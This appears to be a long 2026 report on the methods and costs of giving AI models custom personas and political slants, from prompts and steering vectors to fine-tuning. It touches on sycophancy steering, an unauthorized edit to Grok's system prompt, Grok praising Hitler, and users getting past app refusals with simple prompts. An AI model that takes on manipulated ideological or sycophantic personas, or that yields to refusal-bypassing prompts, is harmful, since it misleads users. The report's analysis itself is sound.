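Anyone who builds an assistant on an API can write its system prompt, and changing that prompt changes the persona for all users at once, as xAI has shown with its chatbot Grok. Someone with only a chat window can type the same text as a first message, but it will probably have less effect. Developers train models to respond differently to system prompts and user messages, and *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes the system level as a particularly robust anchor for a persona.

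The model has to process the system prompt again for each reply. Suppose the prompt is 500 tokens long, a conversation has 20 replies, and the API charges $1 per million input tokens. The prompt then adds 10,000 input tokens, which cost one cent.

### Looking up preferred and rejected answers

Examples can make a vague instruction, such as "be warm", more specific. RAG-Pref, which Halloran (2026) introduced in *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, uses preference pairs as examples instead of training on them. Halloran developed it mainly to make AI agents refuse malicious requests, but also tested it on ordinary ones.

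A small embedding model first converts every stored answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a request arrives, the software converts it too and finds the few preferred and few rejected answers with the most similar lists. It adds both groups to the system prompt, with an instruction to follow the preferred examples and avoid the rejected ones. Because only the prompt changes, this method needs only API access to the model.

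Halloran timed the method on a 14-billion-parameter model and a single GPU. Preparing the stored answers took about six seconds, while DPO on the same pairs took 13.3 hours. RAG-Pref's longer prompts made it slower at answering the 115 test requests, which took 1.8 hours compared with 1.4 hours for the DPO model. At that rate, RAG-Pref would lose the time it saved by skipping training after about 33 runs through the test, so training might take less time overall for a heavily used assistant.

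Retrieval with RAG-Pref improved a model less than DPO training on one benchmark and matched it on another. On AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges answers against those of a reference system, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B won 9.4% of comparisons. Its win rate rose to 10.9% with RAG-Pref, 12.9% with DPO and 19.5% with both. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of ten, RAG-Pref and DPO each scored about 6.0. Both benchmarks measure general quality rather than a persona, and someone still has to supply the preference pairs.

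Halloran also proves that the rejected examples add information, assuming they influence the model's answers at all. The proof doesn't show that this influence improves the answers. The scores are better evidence of that, since leaving out the rejected examples lowered the score from 19.5% to 16.8%.

### Adding a vector to the internal state

A language model consists of a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, its internal state h. Activation steering adds another list of the same length, the vector v, usually at one layer in the middle of the stack:

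h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the state the other way. The usual way to find v is to collect some responses that express a trait and some that don't, record the internal state during each response, and subtract one average from the other:

v = average state in trait-expressing responses − average state in other responses

Suppose the state had only two numbers, where the first happened to track flattery and the second length. Two flattering responses have the states (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). Two plain responses have the states (1, 2) and (1, 0), which average (1, 1). The flattery vector is therefore (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1).

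If the model is in state (1, 2), steering with α = 0.5 moves it to (2.5, 2.5), and α = −0.5 moves it to (−0.5, 1.5). The positive push makes the answer more flattering but also somewhat longer, because the flattering examples happened to be longer. With α = 10, the state would be (31, 12), far outside anything in the four examples. Real states have no such neat labels, but steering a real model can also change traits it wasn't meant to change or push the state too far.

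The addition costs almost nothing per token, but the operator has to run an open-weight model or find a host that permits the change, so the main cost of each conversation is serving that model.

### From a description to a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the search for v in *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic. The user describes a trait in plain language, and a language model writes the material needed to bring it out. The pipeline uses five pairs of system prompts and 20 questions (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, *Steering at the Source*, 2026). One prompt in each pair encourages the trait, and the other suppresses it. Asking every question under all ten prompts gives 200 responses.

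Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used a similar pipeline for altruism. They began with a one-sentence description of responses that benefit other people but disadvantage the speaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas, and they collected answers to each under five altruistic and five selfish instructions. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer for altruism from 0 to 100. They kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the selfish one scored less, then subtracted the averages.

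In the dictator game, one player divides $100 and the other has no say. As the divider, Qwen 2.5 7B gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when steered with the vector at α = 3. Steering in the opposite direction had weak and inconsistent effects.

The pipeline can work with small models. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that vectors still work well when small open-weight models write the contrasting prompts. *Neural Transparency* (2025) extracted vectors, including one for sycophancy, from a three-billion-parameter Llama model.

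Chen and colleagues showed that their sycophancy vector could both detect the trait and change how strongly a model expressed it. Izawa and colleagues tested this again with the published prompts and found that the vector worked, but that how well it worked depended a lot on where it was added. They measured how much sycophancy they could add to Qwen 2.5 7B while its answers still scored at least 80 out of 100 for coherence. Adding the vector at the end of a layer, the usual place, gave an average sycophancy score of 22.7 out of 100. Adding it midway through the layer raised the average to 40.1.

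Sycophancy is also easier to change than most traits. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extracted vectors for 53 traits in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, mainly to audit models. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, sycophancy and excessive validation were among the five traits that steering increased most. Traits such as resourcefulness barely moved, partly because the model already scored highly on them. Even so, steering is most effective on the kinds of behaviour that post-training normally suppresses.

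Finding the best layer and strength can take longer than a small training run. Zeng and colleagues tried 30 combinations per trait, which took between 3 and 13 hours on one GPU. The LoRA run in *Balancing the Budget* took an hour. An operator can skip most of the search by copying settings that worked for others.

### Ready-made roles

Some operators may not need to extract a vector themselves, because Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) published a library of role vectors with *The Assistant Axis*. They had models play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 responses for each. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested whether three of these roles, Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge, could make a model less sycophantic. Each role vector points from the model's default state to its state in the role.

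For comparison, the team built a vector specifically for sycophancy from about 2,000 questions with labelled sycophantic and honest answers. This method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), also subtracts averages. The test used 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which agrees with the user. The team asked each question twice, swapping the order of the answers, because Gemma chose option A 93% of the time.

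The main measure was the logarithm of the ratio of the agreeing answer's probability to the other answer's. Before steering, this averaged 1.01 for Gemma 2 27B and 3.00 for Qwen 3 32B. A value of 3.00 means the agreeing answer is about 20 times as likely as the other. Gemma agreed with the user 59.7% of the time and Qwen 84%. The table shows how much each vector changed these figures.

| Vector | Gemma, log ratio | Gemma, agreement rate | Qwen, log ratio | Qwen, agreement rate |
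|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, built for sycophancy | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |
| Random vectors, average | −0.15 | +3.0 points | −0.76 | −1.6 points |

On the log ratio, the three roles averaged 68% of CAA's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. By agreement rate, however, they slightly beat CAA on Gemma but achieved only about 62% of its effect on Qwen, mostly because the Judge vector changed few of the final choices. "Rivalled" is a fair description of the result, but the 98% figure overstates how close the roles came to CAA on Qwen.

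Qwen's log ratio also fell when Kelkar and colleagues added random vectors, so part of the effect in Qwen may come from disturbing the model in any direction. They also used some of the sycophancy questions to choose α, so the role vectors were not entirely free of sycophancy data. They did not compare the role vectors with Chen and colleagues' sycophancy vector.

A model could also score well on this test by disagreeing with everything. Kelkar and colleagues checked Qwen on eight true and eight false factual claims, and it gave the correct fact all 16 times with the Skeptic or Judge vector. This suggests that the vectors don't simply make Qwen disagree, though 16 claims is a small sample.

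A role's name did not reliably predict its effect. Steering toward agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper did not consistently make the models more sycophantic. The Scientist vector reduced sycophancy in Gemma when added and in Qwen when subtracted. An operator who wants a flattering assistant would therefore do better with a vector made for flattery.

### Methods that need less training

System prompts, RAG-Pref and steering vectors made by subtracting averages require no training, although steering needs a GPU to run the model. Other methods leave the language model unchanged but train something smaller alongside it.

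In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to tell apart two kinds of answer, such as budget and luxury recommendations, and used what the classifiers had learned as steering vectors. One version of their chatbot let users set the steering strength with a slider. In a study with 14 people, the steered chatbots matched users' preferences better than one that relied on prompting alone.

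Pref-CTRL, by Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), trains a three-layer helper network on the frozen model's internal states. With the paper's layer sizes, the helper has about 34 million weights, while the model has seven or eight billion. The helper learns to predict the score a reward model would give, and to score preferred answers above rejected ones. As the model writes, the software calculates which small change to the internal state would raise the predicted score, makes the change and repeats this 100 times.

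Pref-CTRL's results were close to those of DPO with a LoRA adapter. On questions from Reddit, a Llama judge rated Vicuna 7B's answers above the human-written ones 73.5% of the time with Pref-CTRL and 71.8% with DPO. With GPT-5.1 as judge, the rates were 53.7% with Pref-CTRL and 56.3% with DPO. Ashrafi and colleagues tested only single-turn prompts and did not report how much the repeated corrections slow the model down.

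| Method | Access | GPU training | Added cost in each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | API, or a chat window with less effect | None | Extra input tokens for every reply |
| RAG-Pref | API and a set of preference pairs | None | Longer prompts; 29% more answering time in Halloran's test |
| Persona or role vector | Weights | None | Almost nothing beyond serving the model |
| Pref-CTRL | Weights | Helper network only | 100 rounds of correction as the model writes |

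Generating several answers and letting a reward model choose one also leaves the weights alone, but the operator pays for all the answers.

### Drift, broken text and side effects

The effect of a system prompt can fade over a long conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly from its assigned persona within eight rounds. One possible reason, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the prompt has less influence as other text accumulates. Llama 2 is an old model, but newer work also finds drift. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with an assigned persona gradually became more like the same models without one. Their safety behaviour also returned to its usual level, so a harmful persona that relies on a prompt may weaken too.

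Software can also lose the prompt altogether. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* mentions several agent programs that failed to restore the prompt when a user resumed an earlier session.

Even the default persona, which comes from training, can drift during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, none of which had a system prompt. All three stayed close to their usual state when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The latest user message predicted the model's state fairly well, so the subject of a conversation seems to matter as well as its length.

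Lu and colleagues then used steering to limit the drift. They measured how far the model's internal state pointed toward the default assistant and added a correction only when that measure fell below a threshold. On prompts designed to draw the model into a harmful role, the method cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

Strong steering can make the text incoherent. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence collapsed sooner when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, stayed within 0.5% of the original for every persona except the hallucinating one, even at strengths where the model's ordinary answers were incoherent. In Kelkar and colleagues' experiment, too much of the Pacifist vector made Qwen repeat the phrase "the truth that is the truth".

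Izawa and colleagues reduced the damage by steering only three attention heads, the small components that carry information between tokens. For a given level of coherence, this controlled the persona best in 20 of 24 comparisons. The exceptions included attempts to amplify harmful traits in Llama.

Moderate steering also changes traits that the operator didn't choose. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models while steering one at a time. Each steering vector significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours on average. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for a random vector. Much of this came from a single pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or more terse.

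The side effects of steering aren't always symmetric. In one Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Comparing the directions of two vectors is therefore a poor way to predict how they will interact. Ong and colleagues developed a better method that uses the unsteered model's internal states. It correctly predicted whether a behaviour would rise or fall in 68% to 78% of the cases with the largest predicted effects.

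Combining vectors is harder still. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits by steering Qwen 3 8B toward both traits at once, at full strength. Both traits appeared in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and the two disrupted each other in 40.

Steering can also change a model's words without a matching change in its actions. Sun and Zhang made a vector for forgiveness and tested it in a game where the other player had previously betrayed the model's trust. With stronger steering, a judge model rated the answers as more forgiving, but the steered model entrusted the other player with less money.

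## What does a custom persona cost in 2026, and which costs have not fallen?

Training a persona into a small open-weight model costs about $50 in late 2026, if the buyer follows a published recipe and it works the first time. Most of that pays for model-generated text, and only about $5 goes to the final round of training. Testing the persona properly can cost a hundred times as much as making it.

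The $50 is an estimate for the recipe in *Open Character Training* at the rates of Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines that lets customers train LoRA adapters on the company's hardware. For Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists $0.44 per million tokens of training, $0.60 per million tokens the model writes and $0.195 per million it reads, or $0.039 if the text it reads is still cached from an earlier request. Huynh (2026) gives the same training rate for July in *Tinker Model Pricing*, written for Beam, a GPU rental company that competes with Tinker for customers.

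### One persona, step by step

The last stage of the recipe trains the model on 12,000 transcripts that it wrote itself. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, they total 12 million tokens, which cost $5.28 at $0.44 per million. The assumed length is high, since Maiya and colleagues needed about eight million tokens, which would cost $3.52.

The model must first generate those transcripts, and 12 million output tokens cost $7.20. It also processes its instructions each time it generates text, and in conversations with a copy of itself, it processes the whole exchange so far before every turn. With 500 tokens of instructions and ten 100-token turns in each of the 2,000 conversations, the input comes to about 24 million tokens, or $4.68 without caching.

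The DPO stage used about six million tokens. Suppose these are 6,000 pairs of 500-token answers. The student's answers cost about $2 to generate. The teacher's answers cost more because it is a larger model that reasons before it answers. Tinker doesn't list the original teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, but it has a newer model from the same family, GLM-5.3-Flash, at $2.11 per million tokens written and $0.84 per million read. At those prices, the teacher's answers cost $22 if it writes two tokens of reasoning for every token of answer and reads 600 tokens of instructions and request each time.

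DPO then needs up to three passes over the pairs: one to record the old model's probabilities, one to compute the new model's, and one to adjust the adapter. Thinking Machines says the extra pass for a custom loss like DPO's raises the computation of a training step by half. But it charges the full training rate even for passes that don't adjust the adapter, so three passes over six million tokens could cost as much as 3 × 6 × $0.44 = $7.92.

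| Step | Millions of tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher writes the preferred answers | 9 written, 3.6 read | $22 |
| Student writes the rejected answers | 3 written, 0.6 read | $2 |
| DPO | 6, billed three times | $8 |
| Student writes the transcripts | 12 written, 24 read | $12 |
| Final training pass | 12 | $5 |
| Total | | $49 |

The choice of teacher affects the total more than anything else. Using the full-sized GLM-5.3 would raise the cost of the teacher from $22 to about $123, and using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would lower it to about $9.

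Training a larger student costs less than its size suggests, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token and Tinker prices them by the number in use. The final pass would cost $18 on Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model with 594 billion parameters, and $384 on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion. Both are larger than GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that outsiders couldn't preference-tune in 2022.

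The first attempt may not work. Maiya and colleagues revised their constitutions after testing early models. Ten full attempts would cost $490 and a hundred $4,900, roughly the range Lambert's rule of thumb gives for developing a new recipe. Someone copying an existing recipe should need far fewer attempts. Huynh mentions a published tutorial in which a simpler kind of training on the same model cost about $25, including failed runs, and reports that new customers get $150 of free credit, enough for three full attempts at the price estimated here. Even in 2023, RightWingGPT, a chatbot tuned to give conservative answers, cost about $300.

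### Prompting, renting and owning

A system prompt is still the cheapest way to start, and buying a GPU is the most expensive. The table compares both with a run on Tinker. It assumes a 2,000-token prompt, 20 replies per conversation, an API price of $1 per million input tokens, and a $2,000 consumer GPU.

| Route | Cost before the first user | Cost afterwards | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The time it takes to write and try out | 4 cents per conversation for the prompt | The persona breaks more easily |
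| Rented training run | About $49 per attempt | Hosting for the trained model | The provider decides which models to offer |
| Own hardware | $2,000, plus $22 per attempt for a rented teacher | Electricity and upkeep | The owner has to maintain the training code |

Owning the GPU saves only about $27 per attempt, because the teacher is too large to run on it. Ignoring electricity, the buyer would need about 74 attempts to recover the $2,000, so buying one makes little sense for a single persona. However, the machine can also serve the finished model, which no provider can withdraw. That model can be reasonably good, since the best open models that run on a consumer GPU trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

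People who can write their own training code can also rent a GPU by the hour. Huynh assumes $1.30 an hour for a suitable one and a conservative speed of 14 million training tokens an hour, or about $0.09 per million tokens. The final pass would then cost $1.11 instead of $5.28. But a rented GPU still costs money while its user is fixing a bug, whereas Tinker doesn't charge for idle time. Huynh thinks renting becomes cheaper once the GPU is busy 40% to 50% of the time. For a model this small, the crossover based on his own numbers is nearer 21%, because a GPU that busy processes about three million tokens an hour, which would also cost $1.30 on Tinker.

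### When a long prompt costs more than training

An operator pays for a system prompt again with every reply, so a popular assistant can eventually spend more on its prompt than training would have cost:

conversations to break even = one-off cost / (prompt length × replies per conversation × price per input token)

A 2,000-token prompt adds 40,000 input tokens to a conversation with 20 replies. The table shows what those tokens cost at three prices: the $1 API's price, Tinker's ordinary reading rate for Qwen3-8B, and the rate for the same model when the prompt always comes from the cache.

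| Price per million input tokens | Prompt cost per conversation | Break-even after one $49 run | Break-even after ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 4 cents | 1,225 conversations | 12,250 |
| $0.195 | 0.8 cents | about 6,300 | about 63,000 |
| $0.039 | 0.16 cents | about 31,000 | about 314,000 |

A busy assistant passes most of these thresholds quickly, but a hobby project may never reach the lowest one. If caching cuts the price of the prompt by 80%, training takes five times as many conversations to pay for itself.

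These figures assume that the trained model needs no prompt and otherwise costs the same to serve, which often isn't true for a small operator. Tinker's own hosting is still in beta and covers only the Inkling models, so the owner of a tuned Qwen3-8B has to export it and host it elsewhere. Running a GPU continuously at $1.30 an hour costs $936 a month. Even if dropping the prompt saved 4 cents per conversation, it would take 23,400 conversations a month to cover that cost. Huynh suggests a host that switches off between requests, which avoids most of the problem (Beam sells one). Still, an operator with a few hundred users has little financial reason to train. A better reason is that prompted personas tend to slip back into the voice of a generic assistant.

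### Why machine-written text keeps getting cheaper

Of the $49 spent on the run, $36 paid for text generated by models, and that part of the cost will probably fall. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question.

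This makes synthetic data cheaper because a teacher only has to be good enough to play the persona. Once a cheaper model meets that standard, the buyer can switch to it, and the same goes for the models that write requests or judge answers. The saving depends on switching, because the price of a particular model, or of an hour on a particular chip, can rise even as the price of a fixed level of ability falls sharply. In July 2026, Tinker raised its price for text generated by Qwen3-8B from $0.40 to $0.60 per million tokens and its training price from $0.40 to $0.44, and blamed the cost of compute. Amazon raised some of its prices for reserved GPUs by about 20% the same month, the Miami Herald reported.

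A 13-fold yearly fall in cost is probably too optimistic for persona data. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Playing a sarcastic assistant doesn't take a frontier model, so the slower rate seems more appropriate. It would cut the teacher's $22 to just under $5 after a year, compared with $1.70 at the 13-fold rate. None of the five benchmarks measures role-play, and the rate depends heavily on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work that found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics test and a 3.2-fold fall on another.

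Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's post, pointed out that AI companies have been selling at a loss with investors' money, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy. If so, some of that fall could reverse.

### Human reactions and skilled judgment

Answers written by a teacher model can show another model how a persona talks, but not how people respond to it. To build an assistant that earns people's trust, keeps them coming back or changes their minds, a developer needs records of real people responding in those ways. Even at an assumed $2 per conversation, the 56,283 conversations used for one persuasion reward model would cost about $113,000. A company with millions of users collects such records in the course of business, but a newcomer has to pay for them or use models to simulate people and then check the simulation against real people.

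Running the training takes less skill than it used to. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 403* describes a single function that handles the whole DPO run, including the old model's probabilities. It recommends one to three passes through the data to limit overfitting. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* adds that the model must already produce answers somewhat like those in the pairs. If it doesn't, the developer should first train it briefly by imitation, or collect new pairs from the model's own answers. If a run goes wrong for this reason, somebody has to recognise it. At an assumed $100 an hour, an eight-hour day of a specialist's time costs 16 times as much as the run.

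### From a demonstration to a dependable product

Even automated tests can cost more than a $49 training run. Maiya and colleagues' trait test requires 25,000 answers, each assessed by a judge model. If each answer takes the student 200 input tokens and 300 output tokens, and each assessment takes GLM-5.3-Flash, as the judge, 500 and 200, one round costs about $27. The team ran the test with three wordings of the instructions, which would cost about $80 at these rates.

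That test measures a persona's average tendencies. It would be enough for a demonstration, where the assistant has to stay in character for a few dozen conversations that its maker has chosen. A product has to work for strangers who are upset, confused or trying to break it, and keep working after every update. Rare failures matter much more in a product, and they are expensive to find.

Suppose a persona does something seriously wrong in one of every 1,000 conversations. A trial of 100 conversations will miss the problem about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). A tester needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the persona is then used in 100,000 conversations a month, about 100 of them will go wrong.

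Reading the 3,000 conversations at five minutes each would take a person 250 hours, which costs $5,000 at $20 an hour. GLM-5.3-Flash could read them all for about $13, at 5,000 tokens per conversation. The real saving is smaller if the model misses things a person would notice, which is more likely if it also wrote the training answers.

A commenter called Mira wrote under Roodman and Bye's post that benchmarks give the price of "cognition", while finished work also needs retries, checks and a human who signs off. Mira expects the price of all that, the "price of trust", to fall much more slowly. Nobody seems to have measured that price, but there is some evidence that high scores still don't guarantee dependable work. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, according to a November 2026 report listed in its *Our latest work*. None met its standard for employees, not even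 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its capabilities index. Keeping up a persona is different from research and perhaps easier, but it also requires getting things right every time.

Testing also has to start again whenever the underlying model changes. Thinking Machines retired 19 models from Tinker on 12 June 2026, including Llama 3.1 8B, which Maiya and colleagues had used. An exported adapter still works on other hosts, but only with the model it was trained on. A customer who wants to keep improving a persona built on a retired model on Tinker has to train a different model and test it from scratch.

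### Serving and finding users

At Tinker's rates, a conversation on Qwen3-8B with 20 replies of 200 tokens and user messages of 50 tokens costs between 0.4 and 1.2 cents, depending on how much of the text comes from the cache. A million such conversations a month would cost roughly $4,000 to $12,000. Huynh says production hosts are far cheaper than Tinker at high volume, so a large operator should pay less, but its monthly bill would probably still be many times the cost of training. At the top of the market, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill, for both training and serving, at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. Epoch AI also notes that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand still exceeds supply.

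Better and cheaper open models don't make it easier to find an audience, and may make it harder, because competitors can use them too. Epoch AI argues that a fixed level of ability doesn't give a company a lasting market advantage, so it has to keep improving its models or compete on things like integration with other software. A large company can offer a new persona to its existing users overnight. A newcomer who has to advertise at an assumed $2 per user would spend $20,000 to reach 10,000 users, about 400 times the price of the training run.

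## Who can now make an ideologically tuned assistant?

Anyone with a few hundred dollars can now give a language model a political ideology, and a company that already runs a popular assistant can do it by editing a few lines of text. A lone researcher, a platform owner and a covert propaganda network have each done something like this since 2023. As far as anyone knows, none of them spent much on adding the ideology, and only the platform owner had a large audience of its own.

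| Maker | What the maker changed | Known spending | Who saw the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Rozado, a researcher | The weights of an OpenAI model | Under $300 of computing | People he invited to a private demo |
| xAI, the owner of Grok | Lines in the system prompt | Almost nothing per edit, on top of a model it already had | The public on X |
| CopyCop, a covert network | Written instructions, and probably the choice of a model that rarely refuses | Undisclosed; Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the servers | Visitors to more than 300 websites, and followers of friendly influencers |

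### A researcher with $300

In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests. It scored left of centre on 14 and moderate on the other. To show how easily someone could reverse this lean, he used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train Davinci, a close relative of the model behind ChatGPT, and called the result RightWingGPT.

He collected 354 right-leaning answers to questions from political tests and 224 longer answers, partly inspired by conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. He used another OpenAI model to reword the questions and enlarge the dataset, then trained Davinci to imitate the answers. This changed which opinions the assistant voiced, as preference tuning can, but it wasn't preference tuning because the data included no rejected answers.

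RightWingGPT favoured traditional family values, low taxes, military intervention abroad and giving up some civil liberties for security. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT*, Rozado says he chose this mixture as a rough mirror image of ChatGPT, so it doesn't necessarily match what any group of conservatives believes. The model scored right of centre on tests he had kept out of the training data, and everyone in the private demo agreed that its answers leaned right.

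The $300 paid for the computing but not for Rozado's own work. Preparing 578 answers would take about 96 hours at an assumed ten minutes each. He also depended on OpenAI, which ran the model on its own servers and could have withdrawn it.

By 2026, a party manifesto and an open-weight model could replace both the hand-picked answers and the OpenAI account. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) made a separate adapter for each of the major Flemish parties from their 2019 manifestos. For each policy in a manifesto, Gemma 3 27B generated a question a citizen might ask and an answer that defended the policy in the first person. It also generated a rejected answer that argued from an opposing ideology or avoided taking a position. The team trained Gemma to imitate the answers that defended the policies, then ran DPO on the pairs. They compressed the model to 4 bits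 per weight, and the finished party models ran on consumer hardware.

Van Mulders and colleagues used the rejected answers to make the model less neutral. They argue that a model trained by imitation alone gains only a partisan style and falls back on encyclopedic neutrality when challenged. However, they don't compare their party models with prompted ones, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

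The team had three of the party models negotiate a coalition agreement on 22 policy areas, while software looked up relevant passages from each manifesto. Another model compared the result with the agreement the real parties signed in 2019. About 10% of the simulated provisions were fully present in the real agreement, and another 36% were partly present. Gemma 3 came out years later, so it may have learned some of the real agreement's content in pretraining. About 22% of the provisions had no basis in either the manifestos or the parties' opening statements. Many of the provisions that didn't match contained invented budgets, percentages or deadlines. If a party gave such a model to voters, it would state the party's general positions correctly but sometimes make promises the party had never made.

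### A platform owner with a system prompt

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users' posts on X, the social network Musk also controls. In 2025, xAI repeatedly changed Grok's politics by editing its system prompt. Reporters at the New York Times reconstructed the effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under the successive prompts. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

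The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how Grok's answer to whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 changed with its prompt. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. In June, after a user complained that Grok had described right-wing violence as deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Under the prompt of 6 July, which called for "politically incorrect" answers, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

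By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers to the 41 questions had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage quoted by FlowingData. The edits pushed Grok to the right overall, but they were an imprecise way to do it.

The Times also tested a business version that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. That version's answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the prompt, rather than the training, produced most of the slant on X.

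On 8 July, between these two prompts, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a later post, which Willison (2025) reproduced, the @grok account said that xAI had experimented with different versions of the instructions and blamed three lines. One was an instruction to tell it like it is and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply. The last was to answer like a human and keep the reply engaging.

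Only the first of these is about politics. The other two made Grok copy the mood of a conversation, including any hate speech users had already posted. If xAI's account is right, the failure was partly a form of sycophancy, and someone who checked the prompt only for political bias could have missed it. The Decoder instead links the episode to the "politically incorrect" instruction. Both explanations may be partly true, and xAI had an interest in how the public understood the failure.

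A system prompt is also easy to change without authorization. In May 2025, an xAI employee acting alone added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's system prompt, and Grok repeated the idea in public until the company removed the warning.

Even a determined owner has limited control over a model's politics. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports a study of models released by late summer 2025, in which Americans judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models on contentious political questions. This is compatible with the Times's findings, because the Times measured how far Grok's answers moved, not how they compared with those of its competitors. The study suggests that xAI was pushing against a strong tendency in the underlying model.

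### Grok in 2026

Newer versions of Grok can look very partisan on some tests. Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections. It told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT picked the Democrat in 97%. GPT still chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok still chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

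These numbers don't show that either company wanted this result. Much of Grok's behaviour depended on what it found online. Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). The researchers also found additional hidden instructions in some Grok requests. The slant could therefore come from the search results, those instructions or the search terms Grok used. A platform owner who can influence any of these can change an assistant's politics without changing its weights or visible prompt.

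The test also used the API, and the consumer apps refused to answer the same question. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that Parikh later got around the refusals with simple prompts, and that the apps' choices largely matched the earlier ones.

More ordinary requests produce a weaker pattern. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write essays, blog posts and other texts on 107 policy proposals before the Swedish election, collecting 148,302 responses. Grok 4.3 differed most from the other models on subjects such as migration, crime and gender. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but after correcting for multiple comparisons, the team found none that was significantly closer to one party than to the others. Forcing a model to name a candidate turns a slight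 lean into a vote, so the American figures probably exaggerate what most users see.

### When a prompt is not enough

The Grok edits show that a prompt can push a model in a general direction. It is harder to make a model hold one particular position rather than a neighbouring one. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tried to reproduce five American political positions, from the progressive left to the conservative right. In their scheme, a progressive wants to ban fossil fuels immediately, while a more moderate left-winger wants a ten-year transition.

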